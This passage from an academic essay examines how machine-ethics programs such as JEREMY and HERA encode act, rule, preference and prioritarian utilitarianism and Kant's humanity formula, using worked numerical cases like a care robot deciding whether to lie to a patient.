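Even if McDowell is right about morality, some modules could still represent their theories faithfully. He is suspicious of utilitarianism partly because it promises a procedure for deciding what to do. But act utilitarians state a principle, and a module can represent it faithfully whether or not it is true. O'Neill (1998), in *Universalism and particularism*, notes that defenders of principles also think people need judgment to apply them. Needing judgment to apply a principle is a different problem from having no principle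 to state.

The argument directly undermines only modules for theories that their own defenders say cannot be written as principles. McDowell's version of virtue ethics is one such theory, and many care ethicists also distrust general principles. Some accounts of virtue give rules a larger role than McDowell's does, so the argument does not apply equally to everything a designer might call virtue ethics.

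Where the view that a theory cannot be written as principles does apply, it limits the module's scope most clearly, since no finished set of rules will cover every case. If generalizations hold for the most part, a module that follows them will still usually give the right verdict. However, its mistakes may be concentrated in the unusual or contested cases for which people consult several theories, because rules are most likely to fail there. The module cannot reliably warn users of exceptions, because recognizing them takes a sensitivity it lacks.

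Such a module can match a virtuous person's verdicts more easily than their reasons. Suppose it assigns +5 to comforting the friend and −1 to missing the party, and outputs that one should comfort the friend. The verdict is right, but the module has weighed the loss of the party, which McDowell's virtuous person would not count at all. The modeller could leave the party out, but the module would then depend on the modeller's judgment of what matters, which is most of what McDowell means by virtue.

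McDowell's prediction can be tested, at least roughly. Designers could publish a finite set of principles and let virtue ethicists choose new cases, including some meant to break it. If the principles kept matching the verdicts on which the virtue ethicists agreed, that would be evidence against uncodifiability. The designers would have to fix the principles in advance, because Holton's view lets them explain any single failure afterwards by adding a principle. If they ran several rounds and needed fewer amendments each time, that would also count against McDowell, but if new exceptions kept appearing, that would support him.

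The judges would have to be chosen before anyone saw the results. Otherwise, a defender of uncodifiability could dismiss any judge who agreed with the rules as insufficiently virtuous, and no result could count against the view. A learned system that passed the same test would be evidence against Dreyfus's claim about computers, but it would refute McDowell only if someone could extract a usable set of principles from it.

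## What the utilitarian modules add up

Act utilitarianism can be codified, and its principle looks easy to program. The program gives each outcome a number and chooses the action with the highest total. But it can do this whatever the numbers measure. Tolmeijer and colleagues write that consequentialists call an action good if it maximizes "well-being or utility". In software, "utility" is only the name of the number, so a program can maximize utility without maximizing well-being.

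The economist Amartya Sen, in *Utilitarianism and Welfarism*, divided utilitarianism into three claims:

- Consequentialism: whether a choice is right depends only on how good its outcome is.
- Welfarism: how good an outcome is depends only on the well-being of the individuals in it.
- Sum-ranking: one outcome is better than another if its total well-being is higher.

People can accept some of these claims without the others. Someone who wants to minimize violations of rights accepts consequentialism but rejects welfarism. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to the worse off, rejects only sum-ranking. *Welfarism and Utilitarianism* (Ng 1990), which defends both views, describes welfarism as utilitarianism without sum-ranking.

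### JEREMY adds up pleasure

JEREMY, named after Jeremy Bentham, comes closest to classical utilitarianism. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) explains that the user describes each available action and names the people it affects. For each person, the user estimates the amount of pleasure, from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable), and its likelihood, which is 0.8 (very likely), 0.5 (somewhat likely) or 0.2 (not very likely). JEREMY multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products for each action and recommends the action with the highest total. If actions tie, it presents all of them.

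Suppose JEREMY had to advise the care robot on whether to lie to Mr. Smith, and that he has a daughter. If the robot lies, he may get much more pleasure from life because of his better health, but his daughter may find out and be annoyed. If it tells the truth, he will very likely enjoy resting, and his daughter will feel no different. With some illustrative estimates, the calculation is:

| Action | Mr. Smith | Daughter | Total |
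|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tell the truth | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 0 × 0.8 = 0 | 0.8 |

JEREMY would recommend telling the truth. It assigns no separate value to the false belief, because a hedonist thinks a false belief is bad only if it makes someone feel worse. HERA's model of the same case counts the false belief as −1 regardless of how Mr. Smith feels.

A fuller version of the formula also multiplies by how long the pleasure lasts, for example in days, but the input screen that Anderson and colleagues describe does not include this. Duration can change the answer. If Mr. Smith enjoyed his better health for 100 days, his daughter stayed annoyed for 10 and the pleasure of resting lasted for 30, lying would score 95 and telling the truth 24. Users could allow for duration when choosing between "somewhat" and "very" pleasurable, but the scale stops at 2.

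Bentham's list was longer, with seven items according to MIT OpenCourseWare (2008): intensity, duration, certainty, nearness in time, the chance that more of the same feeling will follow, the chance that the opposite feeling will not follow, and the number of people affected. JEREMY takes direct input on intensity, certainty and the people affected. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified the input.

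Even so, JEREMY satisfies all three of Sen's claims. It also counts everyone equally, because the same answer produces the same number for every person.

Anderson and colleagues think act utilitarianism is inadequate because it could permit killing one person to save five. They prefer an approach with several duties, like the one in JEREMY's companion system, W.D. Their objection doesn't count against JEREMY's fidelity, because a faithful act utilitarian module has to permit the killing if it produces the most utility.

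### HERA adds up numbers without people

HERA attaches its numbers to consequences, such as "five die" or "Mr. Smith is healthy". The modeller doesn't have to say whose well-being a number measures, or whether it measures well-being at all. Lindner and colleagues regard the lack of explicit agents in their models as a limitation for principles that depend on whether someone harmed by an action also benefits from it.

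The utilitarian module satisfies the first of Sen's claims. Its formula adds up the utilities of consequences and leaves out the utility of the action itself. In the second model of the care robot, the modeller gives the −1 to the act of lying instead of the false belief, so the utilitarian total for the lie rises from 4 to 5. The module also satisfies sum-ranking, in the sense that it ranks options by a sum.

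HERA's utilities are difficult to reconcile with welfarism because they do not show whose well-being they count. A utility of +5 could mean that one person gains a great deal or that five people gain a little. An act utilitarian would treat these as equal, since the total is the same, but would reach that total by adding up the well-being of particular people. HERA takes the number as input, whether or not the modeller has done this addition. A modeller who gave a friend's death −10 and a stranger's death −1 would break the rule that everyone counts equally, and the module could not detect it.

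The numbers can also be hard to interpret. In the lying case, the lie gains 10 points by turning ill health (−5) into health (+5), but the false belief subtracts only 1 point because its absence has no number. If the modeller thought the false belief much worse and gave it −7, the lie would still score higher, at −2 against −5 for not lying. The module's arithmetic is correct, but a modeller who compared only the −7 with the +5 would expect the opposite verdict.

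### Weighing events by values or by rights

*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) separates what is good from what is right. One part of the program classifies events as good or bad, and another uses the results to determine which actions are permissible. The theory of the good can therefore change while the rest of the act utilitarian module stays the same.

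The utilitarian modules offer two theories of the good. Under the theory based on values, an event is good if it displays a value such as helpfulness and bad if it displays the opposite. Under the theory based on rights, an event that involves people is bad if it negates a right and good if it does not. The program then multiplies the number of people the event involves by how much their group matters and how important the value or right is. It subtracts the bad results from the good ones to get the event's weight, and adds up the weights of everything an action causes. An action is impermissible if another action has a higher total.

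Berreby and colleagues use the example of a doctor choosing between three experimental treatments for a serious disease, each for 100 patients. Every group and every value or right has a weight of 1. When the value is helpfulness, curing a patient counts +1, killing one −1 and leaving one unchanged 0. Under the right to life, an unchanged patient also counts +1, because the treatment has involved that person without violating the right. Berreby and colleagues give the number of patients cured minus the number killed, which is the helpfulness total. The right-to-life totals follow from their rules.

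| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Helpfulness total | Right-to-life total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The act utilitarian module permits only Gamma if the doctor values helpfulness, and only Alpha if the doctor goes by the right to life. The patients, the treatments and the formula for the right action are the same in both cases.

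Neither total measures well-being directly. A utilitarian would want to know how good life with the disease is. Suppose a cured patient's life counts as 1, death as 0 and life with the disease as some number q between them. The totals are then 15 + 65q for Alpha, 30 + 45q for Beta and 50 + 20q for Gamma. Gamma is best if q is below 7/9 (about 0.78), and Alpha is best if q is above that. Ranking by helpfulness gives the same order as setting q to 0.5, and ranking by the right to life gives the same order as setting it to 1, which treats having the disease as no worse than being cured. Each version therefore gives the verdict a utilitarian would give under one assumption about the disease, without requiring anyone to state or defend that assumption.

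Another problem is that the program applies group weights in the same way whatever the reason for them. Berreby and colleagues suggest that saving children might matter more than saving adults. A utilitarian could agree if the children would gain more years of good life, but not if the same gain counted for more because a child received it. Berreby and colleagues do say that assigning these weights is not trivial and that their method is only an introduction to the possibilities.

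### Comparing outcomes without adding

The consequentialist module that Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier describe in *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas* compares decisions without adding up their consequences. It divides the facts that would result from each decision into positive and negative ones. One decision is better than another only if its positive facts are preferable to the other's positive facts and its negative facts to the other's negative ones. If either comparison fails, the module returns "undetermined" for both decisions.

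In the trolley case, five survivors are preferable to one and one death is preferable to five, so switching the trolley is acceptable and doing nothing is unacceptable. The two comparisons must agree here because everyone in the case either survives or dies.

They can disagree elsewhere. In the treatment case, Gamma brings the most cures and the most deaths, followed by Beta and then Alpha. If the modeller lists cures as positive facts and deaths as negative ones, no treatment is better than another on both counts, so all three are undetermined.

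This is a partial order, a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Its disadvantage is that a large benefit can never make up for a small harm. Suppose one treatment cures ninety patients and gives one of them a headache, while another cures ten and has no side effects. If cures and headaches are the only facts in the model, the module cannot choose between the treatments, but any utilitarian could. Bonnemains and colleagues conclude that judging a decision is sometimes impossible with consequentialist ethics. This is true of their module, but not necessarily of a theory that allows people to weigh benefits against harms.

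"Undetermined" is a sensible answer when nobody knows how to compare two harms. Bonnemains and colleagues admit that they have not explained where the preferences come from, and that some pairs of concepts may be nearly impossible to rank. HERA would require a whole number for each harm anyway, so its verdict would not show the uncertainty.

Their account of who matters is less clear. They define a positive fact as one that is beneficial for the agent. Taken literally, this would make the module egoistic. But they assume all human lives are equal and count strangers' survival as positive in the trolley case, so they probably mean whatever the agent considers beneficial.

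On Sen's three claims, the four systems compare as follows:

| System | Judges by outcomes | Judges outcomes by well-being | Ranks by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEREMY | Yes | Yes, as pleasure | Yes |
| HERA | Yes | Only if the modeller's numbers measure it | Yes |
| Berreby and colleagues | Yes | Not in the published example | Yes |
| Bonnemains and colleagues | Yes | Only if the agent's preferences follow it | No |

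Bonnemains and colleagues call their module consequentialist, not utilitarian, so they do not promise the other two claims.

### What a single number leaves open

Even a number meant to measure well-being doesn't show which theory of well-being produced it. Suppose Mr. Smith would prefer a short life on the sofa to a long one with daily exercise. A hedonist would ask which life contains more pleasure, while a preference utilitarian would give weight to Mr. Smith's preference. HERA's +5 for health could come from either of them, or from a doctor who simply thinks health is good.

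Adding up pleasure also requires comparing one person's with another's. JEREMY counts "very pleasurable" as the same amount of pleasure for Mr. Smith as for his daughter, although two people may use the words differently. Lander University's *The Hedonistic Calculus* identifies putting numbers on pleasure as the major problem for such a calculation.

Economists can derive utilities precisely from a person's choices between gambles, but these utilities may not measure well-being. The economist John Harsanyi used such utilities, named after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in an argument for utilitarianism. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (Greaves, 2017) describes Sen and John Weymark's objection that Harsanyi may have shown that overall good is a sum of these utilities, but had not connected them with well-being, so utilitarianism did not follow.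 There is less reason to think that HERA's integers measure well-being, since the modeller can choose them without consulting anyone's preferences.

Utilitarians also disagree about whether the right act is the one that actually turns out best or has the best expected outcome, meaning the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. JEREMY uses expected pleasure, but only roughly, because it cannot represent a certainty. HERA's equations fix what each action will cause. When the utilities are uncertain, HERA calculates the probability that an action is permissible rather than its expected utility.

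In the cake example, the utilitarian probability for baking stays at 0.50 after people praise a cake. But the expected utilities, calculated from the paper's numbers, are now 0.6 for baking and 0 for killing, so someone who maximized expected utility would already bake the cake. Lindner and colleagues say their model predicts that utilitarians will find the praise less informative than followers of double effect will. That prediction applies to utilitarians who ask how likely an act is to be the best one, not to those who maximize expected utility.

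### A test of rightness or a way of deciding

Rosenqvist's *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism* (2020) states the theory as a test of rightness, under which an act is right exactly when, and because, no alternative would bring a better balance of pleasure over pain. LibreTexts' *Hedonic Calculus* describes Bentham's calculation as a decision procedure that a confused utilitarian can use to work out what to do. One can accept the test and reject the procedure. A paramedic who stopped to estimate everyone's pleasure would save fewer people than one who followed their training, so following the training would do better by the test.

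JEREMY and HERA are procedures. Anderson and colleagues argue that a program like JEREMY could follow the theory at least as well as a person with the same data, because it can do the arithmetic strictly, stay impartial and consider every possible action. This answers some of the usual objections to calculating, particularly that people are slow and favour themselves. But JEREMY's user still supplies the list of actions and all the estimates. If the user overestimates their own pleasure or forgets the best option, JEREMY can recommend the wrong action even though its arithmetic is correct.

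In these modules, "permissible" therefore means that an action has the highest total among the options in the model, given the model's numbers. The action could still be wrong by utilitarianism's own standard.

### Whether HERA needs a theory of the good

HERA's designers have a reasonable reply to much of this. Lindner and colleagues write that the utilitarian principle "presupposes some theory of what is good", so they never claimed to supply one. Utilitarians often separate what is good from what to do about it, and Berreby and colleagues build their program around the same distinction. On this view, the modeller is responsible for making the values represent welfare, and the module only has to find the highest total, which it does correctly.

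The reply defends the formula but doesn't justify calling it utilitarian. Suppose a modeller who believes that lying is almost never justified assigns a utility of −1,000 to Mr. Smith's false belief. The lie now scores −995 and refraining scores −5, so the utilitarian module forbids the lie. The result would be labelled utilitarian, although the modeller had only entered a strong objection to lying as a number. "Highest total utility" would be a more accurate name for what the module checks.

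HERA's utilitarian module could also be more faithful without a more powerful logic. It could require the modeller to assign every utility to a named person and state which theory of well-being it is based on, then calculate the total from these entries. The combined model already lists persons for the Kantian module, so the utilitarian module could use the same list.

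## How rule, preference and prioritarian versions change the verdict

Even if HERA's utilitarian module listed every person and specified a theory of well-being, it would apply only one version of utilitarianism, which evaluates each act separately and adds up the results without further weighting. Other versions can give a different verdict on the same facts.

Suppose a care manager must divide help among three people. Option A leaves them with well-being of 10, 10 and 1, and option B leaves them with 7, 7 and 6. Suppose also that if people generally accepted a rule permitting choices like A, the loss of trust would reduce well-being by 2 units per case.

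| Version | Option A | Option B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 10 + 10 + 1 = 21 | 7 + 7 + 6 = 20 | A |
| Prioritarian, using square roots | √10 + √10 + √1 ≈ 7.32 | √7 + √7 + √6 ≈ 7.74 | B |
| Rule utilitarian | 21 − 2 = 19 | 20 | B |

A preference utilitarian would first ask what the numbers measure, because this version changes what goes into the sum.

### Judging acts by rules

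Rule utilitarians work out which rules would do the most good if people generally accepted them, and judge acts by those rules. Following Richard Brandt, the philosopher Brad Hooker developed a more precise version, in which the right code of rules is the one that would have the greatest expected value if 90% of people in each new generation internalized it. An act is wrong if that code forbids it. *Variable Versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism* (Hooker and Fletcher, 2008) defends this version.

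Teaching a code is also a burden, especially if the rules are complicated or demand a lot of sacrifice. If V(C) is the expected benefit of code C when 90% of people accept it, and T(C) is the burden of getting people to accept it, the right code has the highest value of V(C) − T(C).

In the example, the 2 units represent the loss that results when people know a care manager may leave one of them with almost nothing. They might hide their problems or stop asking for help. A single choice of A would hardly affect general trust, so an act utilitarian would not normally subtract the 2 units. A rule utilitarian would, and any loss above 1 makes B better.

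It is hard to know how large such a harm would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) describes a dispute about whether trust would break down in a society where everyone makes every moral decision by calculating the overall good. Hodgson, Hospers and Harsanyi argued that it would, while Singer and Lewis argued that it would not.

The 90% figure is disputed too. Hooker wanted a code for the whole of society, but one that also covered people who reject it. If everyone accepted the rules, nobody would need rules for dealing with people who break them. Michael Ridge objected that 90% is arbitrary and proposed averaging a code's value over all levels of acceptance. Hooker and Fletcher reply with a simplified example that uses three levels:

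| Acceptance | Value of code A | Value of code B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 323 |
| 50% | 100 | −10 |
| 1% | 100 | −10 |
| Average | 100 | 101 |

Ridge's method selects code B, even though that code is much worse at every level except full acceptance. Hooker and Fletcher admit that their reasons do not require a rate of 90%. A programmer would therefore have to choose an acceptance rate, and that choice could change which acts the module permits.

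Hooker's code also includes a rule to do good for others "with some priority for those worse off", up to a limit on personal sacrifice. A module with this rule might choose B without any loss of trust, but someone would have to decide how much priority to give the worse off.

### The rule utilitarian module of Berreby and colleagues

Berreby and colleagues describe rule utilitarianism much as Hooker does, but their rule utilitarian module implements something simpler. The modeller lists which acts fall under a rule, and the program adds up their weights. If the total is below zero, it forbids all of the acts. Otherwise it permits them all.

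In the medical case, all three experimental treatments fall under the rule of giving "uncertain cures". Their helpfulness totals are −5 for Alpha, 5 for Beta and 20 for Gamma. Because these add up to 20, the rule utilitarian module permits all three, even Alpha, which kills more patients than it cures. The act utilitarian module permits only Gamma.

The result depends on which treatments are in the model. If Alpha were the only one, the total would be −5 and the module would forbid it. Adding Beta would bring the total to 0, and the module would permit both. But adding Beta would not change how dangerous Alpha is or the effects of doctors generally accepting the rule.

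The module also evaluates each rule separately, checking only whether its total is below zero. A rule of giving only treatments that cure more people than they kill would cover Beta and Gamma and score 25, which is higher than the score for "uncertain cures", but the module doesn't compare the two.

The published code also seems to contain a mistake. It records each act's weight under the name of the rule but leaves out the name of the act, so two acts with equal weights count only once. If two treatments scored −5 each and a third scored 7, the total should be −3, but the program would get 2 and permit all three. The mistake doesn't affect the published example, where the weights are all different.

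The model's biggest omission is the effect of a rule's general acceptance. In the full description of the case, 30 of Gamma's 50 cured patients survive only because they receive organs from the 30 patients who die. A rule utilitarian would ask whether people would still volunteer for treatment if doctors generally accepted such arrangements. The model includes no information about this and would need a list of rival rules, an acceptance rate and an estimate of how patients would respond. HERA's models lack these too, since they describe one agent's options in one situation.

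### Rules that look deontological

Rule utilitarian modules are rare. In 2020, Tolmeijer and colleagues found that nearly all consequentialist implementations were act utilitarian, so they left the distinction between acts and rules out of their classification. They also noted that rule utilitarian systems resemble deontological ones. If the designers of a rule utilitarian system work out the best rules in advance and program only those rules, the running program doesn't show why they chose them.

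One could tell a rule utilitarian module from a deontological one if the program also contained the calculation that selects the rules. In the allocation example, suppose new evidence shows that the loss of trust is 0.5, not 2. The rule permitting A now scores 20.5 against 20, so a rule utilitarian module should switch to A, while a deontological module that forbade A because it wrongs the third person should still forbid it.

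Act utilitarians can follow rules too. On R. M. Hare's two-level view, people should normally think at the intuitive level, where they follow simple, well-chosen principles. At the critical level, they calculate consequences to choose those principles and settle conflicts between them. But what makes an act right is still that it has the best consequences.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four reasons for deciding by rules. People often don't know the consequences, finding out can take more effort than the decision is worth, they make mistakes and favour themselves, and others may stop trusting them. A computer could avoid some of the mistakes, but patients might distrust a care robot that would lie to them whenever it calculated that lying would have better consequences.

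A two-level module would need to report two verdicts. Suppose the care robot follows a rule against lying to patients, but lying to Mr. Smith would have the best consequences. On Hare's view, the robot decided in the right way, but lying would have been the right act. HERA's single verdict of "permissible" or "forbidden" cannot express both judgments.

Nallur and colleagues report that Bauer advocates a two-level utilitarian agent, partly because its rules could be quick to apply and easy to explain. They contrast this agent with HERA, which does not combine fast and slow reasoning.

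### Utility as one of three tests

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, combine rules and utility in another way. (John Hooker, one of the three, is not the philosopher Brad Hooker.) They evaluate action plans, which consist of an action and the agent's reasons for it. An ethical plan has to pass three tests:

- Generalization: the agent can rationally believe that the plan would still be possible if everyone with the same reasons acted in the same way.
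- Autonomy: the plan doesn't interfere with other people's ethical plans without their informed consent.
- Utility: the agent can rationally believe that the plan produces at least as much total expected utility as any available alternative that passes the other two tests.

The utility test resembles the usual utilitarian formula, u(A) ≥ u(A′), but it covers fewer alternatives A′, so a plan can pass even if a forbidden alternative would do more good.

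Kim and colleagues describe a driver who sees a pedestrian dash into the road while another car follows closely behind. Braking could cause a crash, but not braking would kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. They conclude that only braking respects autonomy, because the driver can rationally believe that it might not cause a crash, "even if this is improbable". They therefore don't need to compare utilities, whereas a plain utilitarian would want to know how likely the crash was and how badly it would hurt people.

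The same difference could arise with the lying robot. If patients would stop believing robots that lied whenever it was useful, the lie would probably fail the generalization test, and its benefits to Mr. Smith's health would no longer matter. A rule utilitarian would count the loss of trust as a harm, but could still permit the lie if the benefits were large enough.

Kim and colleagues offer this as a specification, not a finished program. They say that generating the tests automatically would be fairly straightforward, though the utility test would be harder to generate.

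### Preferences and the lying robot

Kim and colleagues define utility as what an agent is rationally committed to valuing, which may differ from what people actually want. Preference utilitarians start from what people want. In *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory*, Harsanyi (1977) argued for defining social utility by individual preferences instead of pleasure. He was also a prominent rule utilitarian, so the rule and preference versions can be combined.

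Harsanyi's method is to imagine having an equal chance of being each person affected, with that person's tastes and circumstances. If the numbers in the allocation example measure how well preferences are satisfied, A offers an average of 7 and B about 6.67, so his method favours A. With a fixed number of people, the average gives the same ranking as the sum.

A simple preference version adds the strengths of the preferences an outcome satisfies and subtracts the strengths of those it frustrates. To apply this to Mr. Smith, one can replace HERA's −1 for his false belief with −w, where w is the strength of his preference not to be deceived. Lying then scores 5 − w and refraining scores −5. Lying is better if w is below 10, refraining is better if w is above 10, and the two tie at 10.

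The threshold depends on how the modeller counts preferences. Lindner and colleagues give credit for avoided deaths in the trolley case but not for an avoided false belief. If avoiding a false belief also earns credit here, telling the truth satisfies his preference and refraining from the lie scores −5 + w. The verdict then changes once w exceeds 5. At w = 7, for example, the lie is permitted without this credit but forbidden with it.

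The 5s also need to come from Mr. Smith's preferences. If the strength of his preference for health is h, the first method gives h − w for lying and −h for refraining, so the lie is wrong once w exceeds 2h. For someone who dislikes exercise and doesn't care much about his health, h might be 2, and the threshold would be 4.

HERA's original −1 fits a different theory of well-being, on which certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for anyone. Lindner and colleagues note that some consequentialists think lying is wrong because false beliefs are bad, which suits this theory. If Mr. Smith had told his family that he didn't mind being tricked into exercising, w would be 0, but the −1 would remain.

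A preference can also count when the person who holds it never learns whether it was satisfied. Under the desire-fulfilment theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts with hedonism, being deceived could make Mr. Smith worse off even if he never found out.

But some preferences probably should not count. The encyclopedia describes someone who wants to count all the blades of grass on the local lawns. They might enjoy doing it, but it is hard to believe that merely fulfilling the desire would benefit them. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, describe a man who doesn't want to read a certain book but wants even more strongly that a woman should not read it. They deny that the second wish must matter more just because it is stronger.

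They also point out that people living under severe oppression may not have the courage to want freedom. Similarly, a patient who has become used to being deceived may hardly mind it. A module that simply entered his low w would treat deceiving him as almost harmless.

A preference utilitarian module would need a list of each person's preferences, the strength of each preference on a common scale, and a way to decide which preferences count. HERA's models record what the agent intends, but not what the people affected want. Nallur's proposal to ask people which ethical principle they prefer would not supply this information.

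*Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot* (2017) reports an experiment in which people talked with a robot about whether a lie was permissible. Participants with utilitarian tendencies argued on both sides, as did those with deontological tendencies. This does not show that the utilitarian participants held different versions of utilitarianism, since they could have disagreed about the facts of the case.

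### Giving priority to the worse off

Derek Parfit developed the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. A prioritarian can express it as f(w₁) + f(w₂) + f(w₃), where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the three people's levels of well-being and f is a function that rises ever more slowly. If f is the square root, raising one person's well-being from 1 to 6 adds about 1.45 to the total, while raising it from 7 to 10 adds about 0.52.

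Prioritarianism differs from valuing equality for its own sake. In Parfit's example, the only way to make everyone's sight equal is to blind everyone. This would increase equality but benefit nobody, so a prioritarian has no reason to do it. In the allocation example, a third option that left everyone at 1 would be perfectly equal but worse than A on any prioritarian formula.

Prioritarians can still disagree about A and B. Raising each number to the power 0.9 gives slightly more weight to the worse off than the plain sum does, and A still scores higher, at about 16.89 to 16.54. The encyclopedia describes the difficulty of choosing non-arbitrary weights as a serious worry about the view, and also includes the objection that giving extra weight to some people's gains may conflict with treating everyone impartially.

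The prioritarian verdict also depends on where the scale's zero is. If everyone's score were 10 higher, A would become (20, 20, 11) and B would become (17, 17, 16). A would still have the larger plain sum, by 1, but it would now also have the larger sum of square roots, by about 12.26 to 12.25. A prioritarian module therefore needs a scale with a meaningful zero, which HERA's utilities do not have. They can also be negative, and a negative number has no real square root.

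Taking the square root of HERA's totals would not change their order, since √21 is still larger than √20. The module would need each person's level of well-being before it added anything up, but its input may not distinguish one person from another. Sen and Williams complain that utilitarians treat people like individual petrol tanks in an analysis of national petrol consumption, where only the total matters.

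The group weights in Berreby and colleagues' program look like a solution, and the encyclopedia uses a similar method in an example. In one outcome, 10,000 people have a well-being of 1 and 100,000 have 10. In the other, the same groups have 8 and 9. The first outcome is better by plain totals, with 1,010,000 against 980,000. If the smaller group's well-being counts five times as much, the second is better, with 1,300,000 against 1,050,000.

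Prioritarian weights have to depend on how well off people are, but a fixed group weight stays the same when their circumstances change. If the smaller group rose from 8 to 20, its gains would still count five times as much, even though its members would now be better off than everyone else.

In a footnote, Kim and colleagues mention two alternatives to their plain sum: making the worst-off person as well off as possible, and combining utility with equity. They set both aside to keep the explanation simple, and say that maximizing utility seems close enough for many practical purposes. It is not close enough in the allocation example, where the worst-off person has 1 under A and 6 under B.

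A module that added up square roots would not necessarily be prioritarian. A plain utilitarian module could use the same formula if the numbers measured money or hours of care. People usually gain less from each additional unit of a resource, so the square root might be an estimate of how much well-being the resource produces. Both modules would choose B, but the prioritarian one would do so because the third person's gain matters more, and the utilitarian one because that gain is larger.

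## Kant's humanity formula as a causal test

HERA's Kantian module includes a list of the people involved, which a prioritarian module would also need, but it has no utilities. For each action and consequence, the modeller records only whom it affects and whether it is good or bad for them. Lindner and Bentzen use these entries to turn Kant's formula of humanity into a test that a program can run.

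They take the core of the formula to be that an agent must consider everyone its action affects as part of its goal, though they don't claim this is exactly what Kant meant.

### The definitions

A Kantian causal agency model lists actions, consequences and structural equations, as HERA's other models do. It also lists background conditions (such as an accident), the people who count morally (including the agent), the good and bad effects on each person, and the goals of each action. The model records whether an effect is positive or negative, but not its size. In a revised version of the paper, Lindner and Bentzen count an effect only if the agent knows about it.

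The module then applies these definitions, using the but-for test for every causal claim:

- **End:** an action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals is good for that person and none of its goals is bad for them.
- **Means, Reading 1:** an action treats a person as a means if something that affects the person helps to bring about a goal. This can be the action itself or one of its consequences, and the effect can be good or bad.
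- **Means, Reading 2:** an action treats a person as a means if the action or any of its direct consequences affects them at all.

An action is permissible if, whenever it treats someone as a means, it also treats them as an end. In symbols, Means(p) → End(p) must hold for every person p. Reading 2 is stricter because anyone who counts as a means under Reading 1 also counts as one under Reading 2.

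Lindner and Bentzen point out that an action can fail this test in two ways. The agent may use someone without aiming at that person's good, or may aim at something that is bad for someone.

### Their cases and verdicts

Both readings give the same verdicts on the following cases:

| Case | Agent's goal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bob kills himself because he is in pain | His death | Forbidden |
| Bob amputates a limb | His survival | Permitted |
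| Bob gives Alice flowers so that Celia will enjoy seeing her thrilled | Celia's happiness | Forbidden |
| The same, but Bob also wants Alice to be happy | Both women's happiness | Permitted |
| Bob borrows $100 from Alice on a false promise | Keeping the money forever | Forbidden |
| Bob lets Alice drown | None | Permitted |

The suicide verdict depends on assuming that death cannot be good for Bob, because he would no longer exist to benefit. If the modeller made relief from pain the goal and marked it as good for Bob, the module would permit the suicide for the same reason it permits the amputation.

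In the flowers case, nobody is worse off, but Bob uses Alice's happiness to please Celia. Lindner and Bentzen admit that this makes the principle demanding. Under it, taxi passengers must have the driver's earnings among their goals, and people who fight off a murderer must aim at something good for the murderer, such as staying out of jail.

The false promise is one of Kant's own examples. In the model, borrowing the money is bad for Alice and leads to Bob's goal of keeping it, which is also bad for her. The model includes only the borrowing and Bob keeping the money, not the promise or the deception. If Alice had knowingly given him the $100 and the modeller had recorded her loss in the same way, the module would forbid him to accept it.

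Lindner and Bentzen find the drowning verdict unsatisfactory. Bob has everything he needs and could rescue Alice, but the test permits him to walk past because he doesn't use her by doing so. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a "meritorious principle", which requires the agent to choose, from the permitted actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. Rescuing Alice benefits one person and refraining has no goal, so Bob must rescue her.

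### Two verdicts on the trolley

The choice of reading matters in the trolley case, where the bystander's goal is the survival of the five people on the main track. Under Reading 1, throwing the switch doesn't treat the person on the sidetrack as a means, because that person's death does nothing to save the five; the five would live even if that person survived. The module therefore permits the action.

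Under Reading 2, the death is a direct consequence of throwing the switch, so the action treats the person on the sidetrack as a means. None of the bystander's goals benefits that person, so the module forbids the action. Both readings permit refraining.

Adding the meritorious principle widens the disagreement between the two readings. Reading 1 alone allows the bystander to throw the switch or refrain. With the principle added, the bystander must throw it, because the action's goals benefit five people. Under Reading 2, the bystander must not throw it.

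Lindner and Bentzen think that Reading 1 is closer to the everyday idea of using someone and that Reading 2 may be closer to what some people expect of Kantian ethics. They see a formal framework's ability to express both as an advantage. Leaving the choice to the modeller is reasonable for exploring Kant's ideas, but a user who sees only a verdict labelled "Kantian" won't know that the other reading would have given the opposite one.

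### Rational nature and welfare

Formosa, in *Dignity and Respect*, identifies what Kant called "humanity" with the rational capacities that all persons have, and notes that rational beings on other planets would have it too. Kant did not use the word to mean the human species or people's welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* says these capacities include the ability to choose and pursue one's own ends.

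An action can damage these capacities while making someone happier. Suppose Bob enjoys drinking until he can no longer think or control himself. His drinking affects him and causes his enjoyment, so he treats himself as a means. But the enjoyment is good for him, so he also treats himself as an end, and the module permits the drinking. Kant praised moderate drinking but held that people must not stupefy themselves. Formosa explains that getting this drunk temporarily destroys the capacities that give a person dignity, for the sake of something the person merely happens to want.

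Formosa gives the same explanation for Kant's ban on suicide. Rational capacities have an incomparably higher worth than relief from a painful condition, so it is wrong to destroy them to get that relief. This argument doesn't depend on whether death could be good for Bob. Formosa also suggests that the ban might not apply if pain from a terminal illness had already permanently destroyed someone's rational agency, a possible exception that the module could not represent.

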